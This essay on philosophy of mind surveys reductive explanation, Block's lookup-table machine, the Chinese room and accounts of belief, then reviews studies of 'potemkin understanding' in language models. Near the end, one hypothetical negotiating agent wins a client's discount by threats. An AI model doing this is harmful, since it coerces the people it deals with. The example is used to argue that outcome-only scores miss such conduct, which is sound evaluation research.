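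For example, after the experimenters remove the platform from the pool, a normal mouse that circles its old position is looking for it. A description of the mouse's muscles, neurons and synapses would not mean the same thing, since someone could understand every word of it without realising that the mouse was looking for anything. Yet changes in the mouse's synapses may explain why it keeps circling there.

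Boden held that a causal account can explain intentionality in the sense of showing that it depends totally on physical processes. Boden later devoted a chapter of *Purposive Explanation in Psychology* (1972) to purpose, reductionism and cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals).

Showing that something depends on a physical process may not be enough to explain it. Suppose physiologists found that a certain pattern of neural firing accompanied every headache, and that stopping the firing always stopped the headache. The headache would then depend on the firing, but one could still wonder why that firing hurts.

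### How chemistry settles what water is

Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, propose a test for whether physical facts fully explain something. A person who knew all those facts and had the concept of the thing should be able to work out the truth about it by reasoning alone. Philosophers call this an *a priori* entailment, because no further experience is needed to know that the other facts follow from the physical ones.

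The test doesn't require a definition. Chalmers and Jackson show this with a kind of example introduced by the philosopher Edmund Gettier. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true, and he has good reason for it, but most readers agree that he doesn't *know* it. They can tell this from the story alone, although by 2001 philosophers had tried for some forty years to define "know" without finding a definition that survived counterexamples.

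Chalmers and Jackson think that "water" works in the same way. The information they would supply has four parts:

- P: all the truths of microphysics, including its laws.
- Q: all the truths about what conscious experiences are like.
- T: the statement that there is nothing in the world beyond what P and Q require.
- I: a "you are here" marker, giving the person's own place and time.

The claim is that PQTI → M is knowable *a priori*, where M is any ordinary truth about water, such as that it is H₂O or that it covers much of the planet. The reasoning is that facts about the positions and movements of particles determine where there are large bodies of liquid, how these flow and freeze, and, with the help of Q, how they look and taste. Someone who understands "water" can then recognise that the clear, drinkable liquid in the rivers and seas around her is water, and she already knows from P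 that it consists of H₂O. If the information had described a world whose rivers and seas contained some other compound, XYZ, she would have concluded that water was XYZ.

Nobody could hold all this information in mind, so Chalmers and Jackson imagine a person with a machine that stores the physical facts, does the calculations and lets her inspect any region of the world. They don't claim that chemists discovered the composition of water by such a deduction.

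### Explaining water without the deduction

Block and Stalnaker (1999) hold in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap* that scientists can explain water by H₂O even if no such deduction is possible. Chemists find H₂O wherever they find water, and the two behave identically. The simplest hypothesis is that they are one substance. Once chemists accept this, they can explain why water boils by explaining why H₂O boils. If someone then asks why water is H₂O, chemists can give their evidence that it is, but there is nothing further to explain, just as there is no explaining why Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens. On this view, the connection between "water" and "H₂O" comes from evidence and a preference for simple theories, not from the concept of water.

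In one of Block and Stalnaker's arguments, which Chalmers and Jackson quote, a woman who has never heard of molecules receives a complete theory of physics and a microphysical description of some boiling water. She can't deduce that water is boiling, because for all she knows, she lives on a planet like Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, where the stuff that people call "water" is XYZ. Chalmers and Jackson reply that she lacks only the information about where she is (I).

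Block and Stalnaker also imagine "ghost heat", a non-physical substance with the same effects as the motion of molecules. They argue that physics doesn't rule it out, so physics can't imply that heat is molecular motion and nothing else. Chalmers and Jackson reply that T does rule it out. They agree that in practice we dismiss ghost heat as an unnecessary complication, but they count this as part of finding out what the world contains, which comes before applying the word "heat" to it.

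These replies succeed because the arguments they answer leave out information that Chalmers and Jackson explicitly include. A third argument is harder to answer. When we decide what we would call "water" in an imagined world, we may be relying on scientific ideas we have picked up, such as the idea that nature tends to be simple. Our verdict would then depend partly on experience, even though it feels like pure reflection.

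Chalmers and Jackson answer by considering a world that is not simple. We could often still say which stuff in it would be water. If the belief that nature is simple affects that judgment too, it can't justify the judgment, because the belief is false of that world. At most, it has shaped the concept we now have. If the belief affects our judgments only about simple worlds, we don't need to assume it beforehand, because a full description of such a world already includes the fact that it is simple.

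This reply is strong when we have a firm verdict, but Chalmers and Jackson admit that we don't always have one. When scientists learned that several diseases caused the symptoms of rheumatism, they came to use the word for the symptoms, but Chalmers and Jackson think they might just as reasonably have reserved it for the most common disease. In such a case, the concept people started with doesn't settle what the word should apply to.

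The two sides disagree most clearly about someone who accepts every fact about the H₂O in the rivers, the rain and the kettle but denies that any of it is water. Chalmers and Jackson think she has failed to apply a concept she claims to have, while Block and Stalnaker think she may understand the word but be reasoning badly about the evidence. On both views she is wrong, and the explanation of why kettles boil is the same. Both sides agree that "water" probably has no exact definition.

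### The gap between firing and feeling

The dispute matters mainly because it applies to conscious feeling as well as to water. In *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), the American philosopher Joseph Levine compared the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres, the nerve fibres that philosophers traditionally use as an example. Physicists can show how moving molecules melt ice, make gases expand and do everything else that heat does, which leaves only how heat feels unexplained.

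The firing of C-fibres might likewise explain how injury makes us pull a hand away and avoid the stove in future. But our concept of pain includes how pain feels as well as what it does, and nothing about the firing seems to explain why pain feels the way it does, or feels like anything at all. Levine called this the explanatory gap. He took it to be a gap in our understanding, and didn't infer that pain is non-physical. According to *Reductive explanation and the 'explanatory gap'*, Jackson (1982) and Chalmers (1996) thought such a gap would support some form of dualism.

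If Block and Stalnaker are right about water, the gap is much less worrying. We could accept that pain is a certain brain process because this is the simplest account of why the two always go together, and it would be a mistake to demand an explanation of the identity. Chalmers and Jackson think this treats the identity as a basic law of nature. A dualist could also predict every pain from brain processes by adding laws that connect the two. Saying that pain is the brain process, rather than that a law connects them, removes the extra non-physical thing but leaves the link unexplained. They argue that no other identity is like this, since a person who knew enough about DNA and inheritance could work out that genes are DNA.

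So the argument about pain depends on whether ordinary identities can be worked out in this way. Polger writes in a reply to Chalmers and Jackson that "humble water turns out to be rather important". If even water fails their test, pain's failure wouldn't show that pain is special.

Belief looks easier to explain by mechanisms than pain, because much of our concept of belief concerns what beliefs do. They come from perception and testimony, combine with desires, and affect what people say and how they act. A mechanism that did all this would leave much less of belief unexplained than the firing of C-fibres leaves of pain. The same is true of understanding, if Ryle was right that understanding consists in what a person can do. Someone who thinks that understanding also requires a conscious feeling of grasping the point will still face Levine's gap, but only for the feeling.

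Chalmers and Jackson believe that the facts about beliefs follow from PQTI, but they restrict their argument to natural phenomena such as water and life. Davidson gives a reason for doubt, since he agreed with Quine that rival interpretations of a person might fit all the evidence equally well. If so, even complete physical information might not settle exactly what Ann believes. This would differ from the gap Levine described, in which a fact about how something feels seems to be left over, because there may be no further fact about what Ann believes.

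### How much of a concept an explanation needs

If a mental term can't be defined physically, that is no reason to think mechanisms can't explain what it names. The meanings of "baking soda", "money" and "water" don't supply physical definitions either, and nobody concludes that these things can't be explained. Fodor's argument shows that explanation by mechanisms doesn't even require a law linking each psychological kind to a physical kind.

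An investigator still needs to recognise what she is trying to explain. The neuroscientists could look for the mechanism of spatial memory because they agreed that a mouse remembers where a hidden platform is if it swims straight there from any starting point. Suppose a critic says that nothing remembers a place unless it consciously recalls having been there. He can accept every result about receptors, synapses and place cells, and agree that they explain how the mouse finds the platform, but he will deny that they explain remembering. More experiments on the same synapses won't settle that disagreement until he and the neuroscientists agree on what counts as remembering.

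## Does it matter how the behaviour is produced?

A word can rule out some causes without naming any. A coroner who finds that someone died a natural death rules out stabbing and poisoning, but she needn't know which disease it was. Mental words might work the same way. "Remembers" may not require any particular arrangement of synapses, yet people might refuse to apply it to something once they learned how it worked. If so, two things could behave exactly alike although the word was true of only one of them, and a purely behavioural definition would be wrong.

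### Reading and reciting

In section 149 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned the idea that knowing the alphabet is a state of some apparatus, perhaps the brain, that explains why a child can recite it. He objected that there ought then to be two separate criteria for the state, one for how the apparatus is constructed and one for what it does. A music box has both, because we can listen to the tune or open the lid and look at the pins on the cylinder. But we don't look inside a child's head to find out whether she knows the alphabet.

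In sections 156 and 157, Wittgenstein applied this to reading, by which he meant only turning print into speech, whether or not the reader understands it. A beginner who knows the page by heart may say a printed word just as a practised reader does, and the same thing may go through both their minds. Wittgenstein noted that we then want to say different mechanisms must be at work in them, but he replied that these mechanisms are only hypotheses we introduce to explain what we observe.

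Wittgenstein imagined people whom a trainer teaches to serve as reading-machines. At first a pupil makes a sound that is roughly right, and the trainer calls it an accident. Later the pupil gets word after word right, and the trainer says that he can read. Wittgenstein thought it made no sense to ask which word the pupil read first unless someone laid down a rule, for instance that it was the first word of his first fifty correct ones in a row. With a real machine that turned marks into sounds, as a pianola does, we could say that it began to read when someone connected certain wires. But in the pupil's case, "reading" meant reacting to written signs in certain ways, and beginning to read was a change in his behaviour.

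Neuroscientists know far more about the brain now than they did in 1953, and training certainly changes it, but teachers could tell readers from reciters long before anyone knew this. Ignorance of the brain is therefore probably not the only reason we talk this way. In another of Wittgenstein's examples, a man memorises a Russian sentence and says it while looking at the printed words, so that people will think he can read Cyrillic. A teacher could expose him by handing him a different sentence. The difference between reading and reciting therefore shows up in what the man *would* do, and a behavioural definition can take account of that. It is much less clear what to say about someone who has memorised every page that anyone could hand him.

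### Aunt Bertha's answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described a machine that does something similar for conversation. He first looked for the strongest behavioural definition of intelligence. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people.

He started from the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in other rooms and tries to tell which is which. If being intelligent meant passing this test, the test could never give a wrong result. But something can pass by luck or fail for an irrelevant reason, so it is better to define intelligence as a disposition to pass.

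But the definition still depends on the judge, who may reject a clever machine for its odd style or be fooled by a stupid one. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed a sentence about their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

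Block therefore removed the judge and defined intelligence as a disposition to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He doubted that a behaviourist could define "sensibly" but assumed for the sake of argument that one could. Finally, he replaced "disposition" with "capacity", because someone who is paralysed or has a reason to play dumb isn't disposed to reply sensibly but still has the capacity to.

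The earlier objections to behaviourism don't refute this definition of intelligence. Putnam's super-spartans can hide their pain, and an actor can fake pain he doesn't feel, but it is hard to see how anything could fake intelligence perfectly in any conversation without being intelligent.

People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagined a large, clever and well-funded team listing all those in which the second party's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team might give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

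The machine is very simple. If the tester types "Do you like cats?", it finds all the listed conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence, perhaps "Only other people's." If the tester then asks why, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It goes on like this until the hour is up.

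This machine can respond sensibly to anything, so it satisfies the definition. But Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the team had done all the thinking. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism. The machine is now nicknamed "Blockhead", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that people often present it as a decisive objection to Turing's test.

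The argument also applies to behaviour other than typing. Block imagined Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Nobody would call the Martians unintelligent for that reason. But there are only finitely many such films of a given length, so a team could in principle store a suitable movement for each one and build a robot that acted intelligently in every situation.

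A critic may say that Block has simply given "intelligent" a new meaning. Block answered with the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so in effect they are playing each other and he can't lose both games. Anyone who finds this out will stop regarding the games as evidence that Jones is brilliant, without changing what they mean by "brilliant".

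The story shows that people already let information about how someone performs a task overturn what the performance suggested. It doesn't show exactly what is wrong with the machine. Block thought the machine was unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, not because its replies came from other people. The same machine, he argued, would be just as stupid if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident. He couldn't say how rich the processing would have to be, but he pointed out that we could reject a definition of "life" that implied paper clips were alive even if we had no better one.

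His view therefore excludes one kind of mechanism without requiring any other, so Martians whose psychology differs from ours can still be intelligent.

Block wasn't sure what he would say if human beings turned out to work like the machine. If "intelligence" refers to whatever processing goes on in humans, he would have to admit that the machine was intelligent, but he was inclined to think that such simple processing couldn't count as intelligence. His hesitation suggests that excluding such machines is less firmly part of the meaning of "intelligence" than "unmarried" is part of the meaning of "bachelor".

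### A table too big to build

The machine would need an absurd amount of storage. Suppose there are 50,000 different tokens, a typical number for a language model, and a conversation is 100 tokens long, which is about 75 English words. The number of possible strings is:

50,000^100 = (5 × 10^4)^100 ≈ 10^470

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, but the machine needs a sensible reply to those too, because a tester may type them.

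Block also described a smaller version, which stores only one reply to each thing the tester might say at each point. If the tester contributes half of the 100 tokens, there are 50,000^50 possibilities, or about 10^235. For the full hour, he estimated 10^1500 strings, assuming a conversation of 100 sentences, each chosen from 10^15 meaningful ones.

Block argued that the machine counts against behaviourism even if nobody could build it, because behaviourists were offering an account of what "intelligent" means, and such an account has to fit every case we can describe without contradiction. It is hard to see what experiment could support the claim that intelligence *is* the capacity to respond sensibly. He added that physics may not rule the machine out. If matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, the whole list might fit into something the size of a head.

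His first answer is enough to refute a definition. His suggestions about infinitely divisible matter and about a smaller vocabulary making the machine feasible are much more speculative. Basic English, a simplified form of the language, has only 850 words, but even if the tester typed just fifty words, there would be 850^50 possible sequences, or about 10^146.

We could also save the definition by making the test longer, just as we could exclude the stored table of sums by requiring correct answers for numbers of any length. Every list of conversations has a longest one, and a tester could keep talking past its end. Block replied that people can't go on for ever either, since they die. We might say that a person could go on if she had unlimited memory and never got bored. Block accepted that in this idealised sense people probably have a capacity that his machine lacks. But to describe the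 idealisation, we have to separate her language processing from her memory and her motives, and a behaviourist can't refer to any of these.

Daniel Dennett, who commented on an early version of the paper at a conference in 1978, proposed a different amendment. He would define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly while avoiding an exponential explosion, in which each extra step of a task multiplies the resources needed. The table fails this condition, since every additional token multiplies its size by 50,000. Block welcomed the amendment as giving up the purely behavioural definition, because it defines intelligence partly by what happens inside the system.

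Block also doubted that the amendment would work. If it requires a system to avoid the explosion completely, human beings may not qualify, since our own methods may only delay it long enough to be useful. And it doesn't exclude a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in your body and makes a robot do whatever you would do. Such a computer might run for ten years as easily as for an hour, because it would only have to keep solving the same equations. Block thought it arguable that this computer wouldn't be intelligent either, but he admitted he had only sketched an argument. Most people will be much less sure about this case than about the table.

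Because the table would be too large to exist, a machine that converses sensibly for an hour on whatever the tester chooses isn't just looking up stored conversations. Its behaviour is therefore some evidence about its mechanism, though not much, since the machine might store some replies whole and work out others. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats whether language models in fact work by lookup tables as a more fundamental question than whether a lookup table could be intelligent.

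### The Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle attacked a much larger class of machines. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) argues against the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. If someone asks whether he ate it, the right answer is no, although the story doesn't mention this.

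Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out when he receives certain others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. To the people outside, one batch is a story, another is a set of questions, and the symbols he hands back are answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. He argued that a computer following the same rules would do no more than he does, so running a program isn't enough for understanding.

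Block objected to the table because its processing was so simple. Searle meant his argument to apply to any program, however rich its processing, since a person could follow the rules by hand without understanding anything. He accepted that machines can think, because he took brains to be machines, but held that thinking requires causal powers equal to the brain's. Block disagreed and thought that some symbol-manipulating systems would be intelligent.

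The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised everything and did the calculations in his head, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer doesn't settle the matter, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as a square clock can have a round face. Searle also argued that the part of him that deals with English knows the story is about hamburgers, while the part that deals with Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which. A defender of the systems reply will say that this is the point in dispute, since the system can say in Chinese what the man in the story ordered. Searle responds that good answers and a program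 aren't enough for understanding, but that is the conclusion he set out to prove.

Dennett and Searle continued the argument in The New York Review of Books. Searle insisted that bits of paper add nothing to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett answered that defenders of the systems reply had never claimed they did, and that the program in Searle's story would have to be many orders of magnitude larger than any yet written. We know exactly what Block's machine does at every step, so we can easily be confident that it isn't thinking. But the Chinese room story describes what it is like to be one component of a vast system, which is a poor guide to the rest of the system.

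### What a believer needs inside

Philosophers also disagree about how much a system's inner workings matter to whether it has beliefs. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) arrange the main accounts of belief by how much inner structure each requires.

Interpretationism, whose main defenders are Davidson and Dennett, is the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of its behaviour as rational. It requires very little of how the behaviour is produced. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage in which Dennett compares an Earthling, who predicts what people will do from their beliefs and desires, with a Martian, who charts their physical movements. The Earthling can predict that Ann will be at the dentist's at three without knowing whether she will walk or take the bus. Someone who knew nothing of beliefs and desires would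 think it a miracle that so many different physical paths ended at the dentist's.

For an interpretationist, the evidence that Ann believes it will rain is that attributing this belief to her helps us predict much of what she does, such as taking her umbrella, bringing in the washing and ringing her sister about the picnic. We would have less reason to attribute the belief if we had to keep explaining away actions that didn't fit it, or if we could predict her behaviour just as well without mentioning beliefs.

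Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, describes the position as the claim that a person believes exactly what an ideal interpreter would judge that they believe. Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, stresses that, for the interpretationist, being open to such an interpretation is what makes someone a believer, not just how we find out that they are one. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* questions whether anything Davidson wrote about the method of interpretation supports his view of the mind.

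Whether an interpretationist should say that the lookup-table machine has beliefs depends on what the ideal interpreter knows. If she can observe only behaviour, the robot version believes whatever Aunt Bertha would believe. If she can look inside, she may find a reason to deny that it has beliefs. Jonathan Bennett suggested one in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, discussing Dennett's claim that we can treat even a thermostat as having beliefs and desires. The same simple mechanism closes the thermostat's switch every time, so we gain nothing by saying that it closed the switch because it thought the room was too cold. By contrast, an animal looks for food in many different ways, and no single chemical explanation covers all of those occasions and no others.

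Bennett's condition doesn't obviously exclude the table. One rule, "find the matching conversation and print the next line", covers everything the machine types, just as one rule covers everything the thermostat does. But nobody can use the machine's rule to predict a reply without searching the table, whereas anyone who knows Aunt Bertha's opinions can often guess what the machine will say.

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to have a suitable pattern of dispositions, whatever produces them. On Robert Stalnaker's version, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, Ann believes it will rain if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if it were going to rain and her other beliefs were true. On this view, belief ultimately depends only on dispositions to act, so the robot that runs on a lookup table counts as having beliefs.

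As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report, Eric Schwitzgebel (2002) included more than behaviour in the pattern. A person who believes it will rain is also disposed to draw conclusions, such as that the picnic is off, and to have certain experiences, such as surprise if the sky stays clear. The more of this pattern we find, the better the evidence that she has the belief. Someone with only part of the pattern is a borderline case. If a woman says it will rain but never carries an umbrella and isn't surprised by the sun, there may be no clear answer to whether she believes it will rain.

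The robot would have all the outward part of the pattern. But if it only searches its list, it doesn't draw conclusions, and there is no reason to think it feels anything. For Schwitzgebel it would be a borderline believer at best. The list counts against it only because a thing that works that way lacks some of the relevant dispositions.

Representationalism, Fodor's view, is the most demanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* states it for belief roughly as follows:

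*S believes that p if and only if S stands in the belief relation to some mental representation P, and P means that p.*

Hoping that it will rain involves a different relation to the same representation. Fodor thought these relations were computational, meaning they consist in how the mind processes the representation.

A representationalist looks for evidence of a single inner state that affects many kinds of behaviour. If interfering with one state in Ann's brain made her leave her umbrella at home, stop predicting rain and leave the washing out, that would be good evidence. If her talk about rain and her umbrella-carrying had entirely separate causes, she might act as if she believed it would rain without actually believing it.

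Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn added a more general argument in 1988. People who can think that Bill is boring and Fred is funny can also think that Fred is funny and Bill is boring. We should expect this if thoughts are built from parts that a thinker can rearrange, as sentences are.

On this view the lookup-table machine has no beliefs, even though its list is full of sentences, because each occurrence of a sentence affects only the stored conversation that contains it. "It's going to rain" may occur in trillions of these conversations, but changing one occurrence to "It's going to stay dry" would leave every other conversation the same.

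Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum defended representationalism against Schwitzgebel's account in 2018. They argued that a state is a belief because of how minds acquire, store and change it, which psychologists can investigate.

Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, argues that Fodor asks for too much. When a frog snaps at a fly, its visual system may represent a fly or only a small dark thing, and either description fits the way the system works. On Fodor's view, everything about how the frog lives could point to one belief when it really has another. Dennett denies that there is any further fact about what the frog believes.

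Dennett's argument is fairly convincing about what exactly the frog believes. It is less convincing about whether something has beliefs at all, because the difference between a lookup table and a brain is visible to anyone who opens them up, not a mysterious further fact. His own amendment to the definition of intelligence also treats that difference as important.

### Knowing how to go on

"Understands" is sometimes closer to "can" than to "believes". Wittgenstein made this comparison in *Philosophical Investigations*. In his example, one person writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and an observer suddenly says "Now I can go on!" The observer may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or simply recognised the series and continued it.

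None of these events *is* his understanding, since the formula might occur to someone who had no idea how to use it. According to Wittgenstein, the circumstances justify the person's claim to understand, presumably circumstances such as having learned algebra and used formulas successfully before. If understanding is an ability, writing 41 next and continuing other series are evidence that he has it, and getting stuck or going wrong is evidence that he doesn't. Wittgenstein saw that there is no particular point at which the person has continued the series far enough to prove it.

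By this standard, the lookup-table machine understands the series, at least as far as anyone can continue it in an hour. A critic who objects that a real ability to continue the series has no such limit would have to explain why the limits on a person's ability don't count, as Block's opponents had to.

The alternative is to think of understanding as a grasp of connections. *Philosophical Investigations* uses the phrase "seeing connexions" for the understanding that comes from a clear view of how we use our words, but the phrase also suits the understanding of a subject such as algebra or the causes of a war. Someone who understands the series in this way knows how its parts depend on one another. She can see at once, for example, that if it began with 3 and the differences stayed the same, every number would go up by 2.

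The machine would give the same answer, because the team thought of the question in advance. But its answers don't depend on one another as hers do. If she came to think that the last difference was 9 instead of 10, she would change her mind about what comes next and about whether the formula is right. Changing one of the machine's stored answers wouldn't affect any of the others. So the machine grasps connections only if grasping them means answering questions about them correctly.

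Teachers seldom have to choose between these two ideas of understanding. No pupil can memorise an answer to every question that might come up, so a pupil who does well on enough unexpected questions almost certainly sees how the answers are connected.

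## Do language models understand?

Teachers can rely on a short exam because they know roughly how pupils go wrong. Nobody knows nearly as much about how language models go wrong. These models train on far more text than any pupil could read, including many textbook definitions and sample exam answers.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. It correctly explained that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it completed an ABAB poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When they asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said no. They thought no human would give this combination of answers. They called it potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that, according to legend, the Russian minister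 Grigory Potemkin put up to impress Catherine the Great.

### Why short tests work on people

Mancoridis and colleagues treat a concept as a set of rules for sorting things, such as poems into haiku and everything else. Let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to the concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0):

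f: X → {0, 1}

One interpretation, f\*, is correct. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that human beings can have, including their misunderstandings. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings for which the following holds:

For every f in F_h, if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

In words, any person who gets everything in S right has understood the whole concept.

Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only two ways. Some think the three lines should have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5, and others think any three short lines will do. The table shows how each group would mark three poems, and how a machine that rejects everything would.

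| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 4-4-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (f\*) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Lines of 5, 8 and 5" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Any three short lines" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Machine that rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set by itself. A person who rejects it must have the correct interpretation, because people with either misunderstanding would accept it. The machine also rejects it, but can't recognise a haiku. By the paper's definition, it has potemkin understanding, because it marks the whole keystone set correctly and yet f ≠ f\*. Each string it gets wrong, such as the 5-7-5 poem, is a potemkin.

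The test works on people only because they misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystone tests are valid for language models if models can have exactly the same interpretations as people. (It would be enough if people could have every interpretation that a model can have.) So this behavioural test depends on an assumption about whatever produces the answers, and nobody can check that assumption by marking the answers. People probably share a few common misunderstandings because they have similar brains and learn in similar ways. Language models are built and trained very differently.

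The underlying account of understanding is still behavioural, since it requires only that f = f\*. If X is finite, a lookup table with the right mark for every string understands the concept perfectly. The assumption about causes matters only when a tester wants to infer the rest of the answers from a few of them.

### Thirty-two concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, such as haiku and analogy, and 11 were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The other nine came from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. The keystone was a correct definition, which the models gave 94.2% of the time.

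The models then had to use the concepts. They classified examples as genuine or not, wrote examples that met extra constraints, and edited examples to make them fit or not fit the concept. The table gives the percentage of failures on concepts that the model had defined correctly.

| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 29 | 43 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 23 | 29 |
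| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| Overall | 28 | 40 | 40 |

The published classification rates are double these. Guessing gets half of such questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the rates to make guessing score 1.

Another test measured how often models contradicted themselves. A model wrote examples and non-examples of a concept, and was then asked in a separate query whether each one was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time. Models that write out their reasoning before answering did much better, with DeepSeek-R1 at 2% and OpenAI's o3-mini lower still.

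In another procedure, a model that had answered a benchmark question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. About 31% of the grades were not what they should have been. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues regard the rate as a lower bound on misunderstanding because the procedure doesn't detect a mistake when the model accepts its own wrong answer. Here o3-mini did no better than average, at 33%.

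These contradictions are also a problem for the definition of potemkin understanding, because no single function f describes a model that treats the same string as both valid and invalid. GPT-4o did this when it wrote a verse as an instance of ABAB and then denied that its lines rhymed.

### How much do the failures show?

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human results for comparison. The post also criticises the study for doubling the rates, which makes them look worse. It halves all three columns to correct this, although only the classification rates had been doubled. Its author still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

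Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether a definition is enough for a keystone. When they required several correct classifications as well as a correct definition, success on further questions became only modestly more likely. To answer the worry that the tasks were too hard, they gave examples of mistakes that they thought no one who understood the concept would make. These examples are weaker evidence than results from human test-takers would have been.

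Some of the tasks seem hard. In one, a model had to invent a game with nine outcomes and a specified number of Pareto-optimal ones, meaning outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Someone could know exactly what Pareto optimality is and still make a mistake. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every game-theory writing task.

For the biases, the right answer was the one that at least two of three psychologists gave about a Reddit post. The models disagreed with that answer between 31% and 41% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it wrote or edited examples of the same biases. The failure rates therefore probably include some slips in calculation and some reasonable disagreements with the psychologists. The "out" and "soft" example is more convincing, because GPT-4o itself judged the rhyme correctly.

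### Newer models

All seven models date from 2024 or January 2025, and developers have released several generations since. Researchers don't seem to have published a replication with current models, though they have run related tests.

In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) gave five newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, definitions from an international standard, some of which they had altered by deleting a phrase or replacing a few words. The models were much better at rejecting altered definitions than at accepting genuine ones, although the researchers had expected them to accept the genuine definitions and miss many of the alterations. Most of the models looked for faults and sometimes invented them. Opus 4.6 was the exception, and often noticed a problem but accepted the definition anyway.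 However, definitions in standards can be terse, so a model may sometimes have good reason to call one incorrect.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating (2026)* compares how well models recognise acceptable answers with how well they list them. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.1 and a Claude Opus model scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at recognising answers, but 0.26 and 0.08 lower, respectively, at listing them. Both models had a large gap on tasks that involved code. The researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have made the gaps larger.

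Newer models can still use a concept correctly in one task and fail at another that seems to require the same knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)*, an overview, calls their understanding "real but uneven" and tied to the statistics of their training text. It reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding rule was the same.

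### Changing the circumstances

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should study AI agents, meaning models that act over many steps in settings such as the web, much as biologists study animals, by observing what an agent does, changing its circumstances and interpreting the difference. In their opening example, two negotiators win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats, so a score that records only the discount can't distinguish them.

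In a robotics study, researchers compared learned programs for controlling a robot's walk with a simple program that produces a fixed rhythm. Both did well on the usual tests. When the sensors were noisy, the learned programs did much worse, but the simple program was unaffected because it doesn't use the sensors. A behavioural test can thus reveal something about a mechanism, just as asking for a three-digit sum can reveal that a program is looking up answers in a table of two-digit sums.

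This is a case for using behavioural tests without committing to a behavioural definition. Cherep and colleagues want to interpret what agents do in terms of the processes that generate it. They also note a lesson from animal research that failing to detect an ability doesn't show it is absent.

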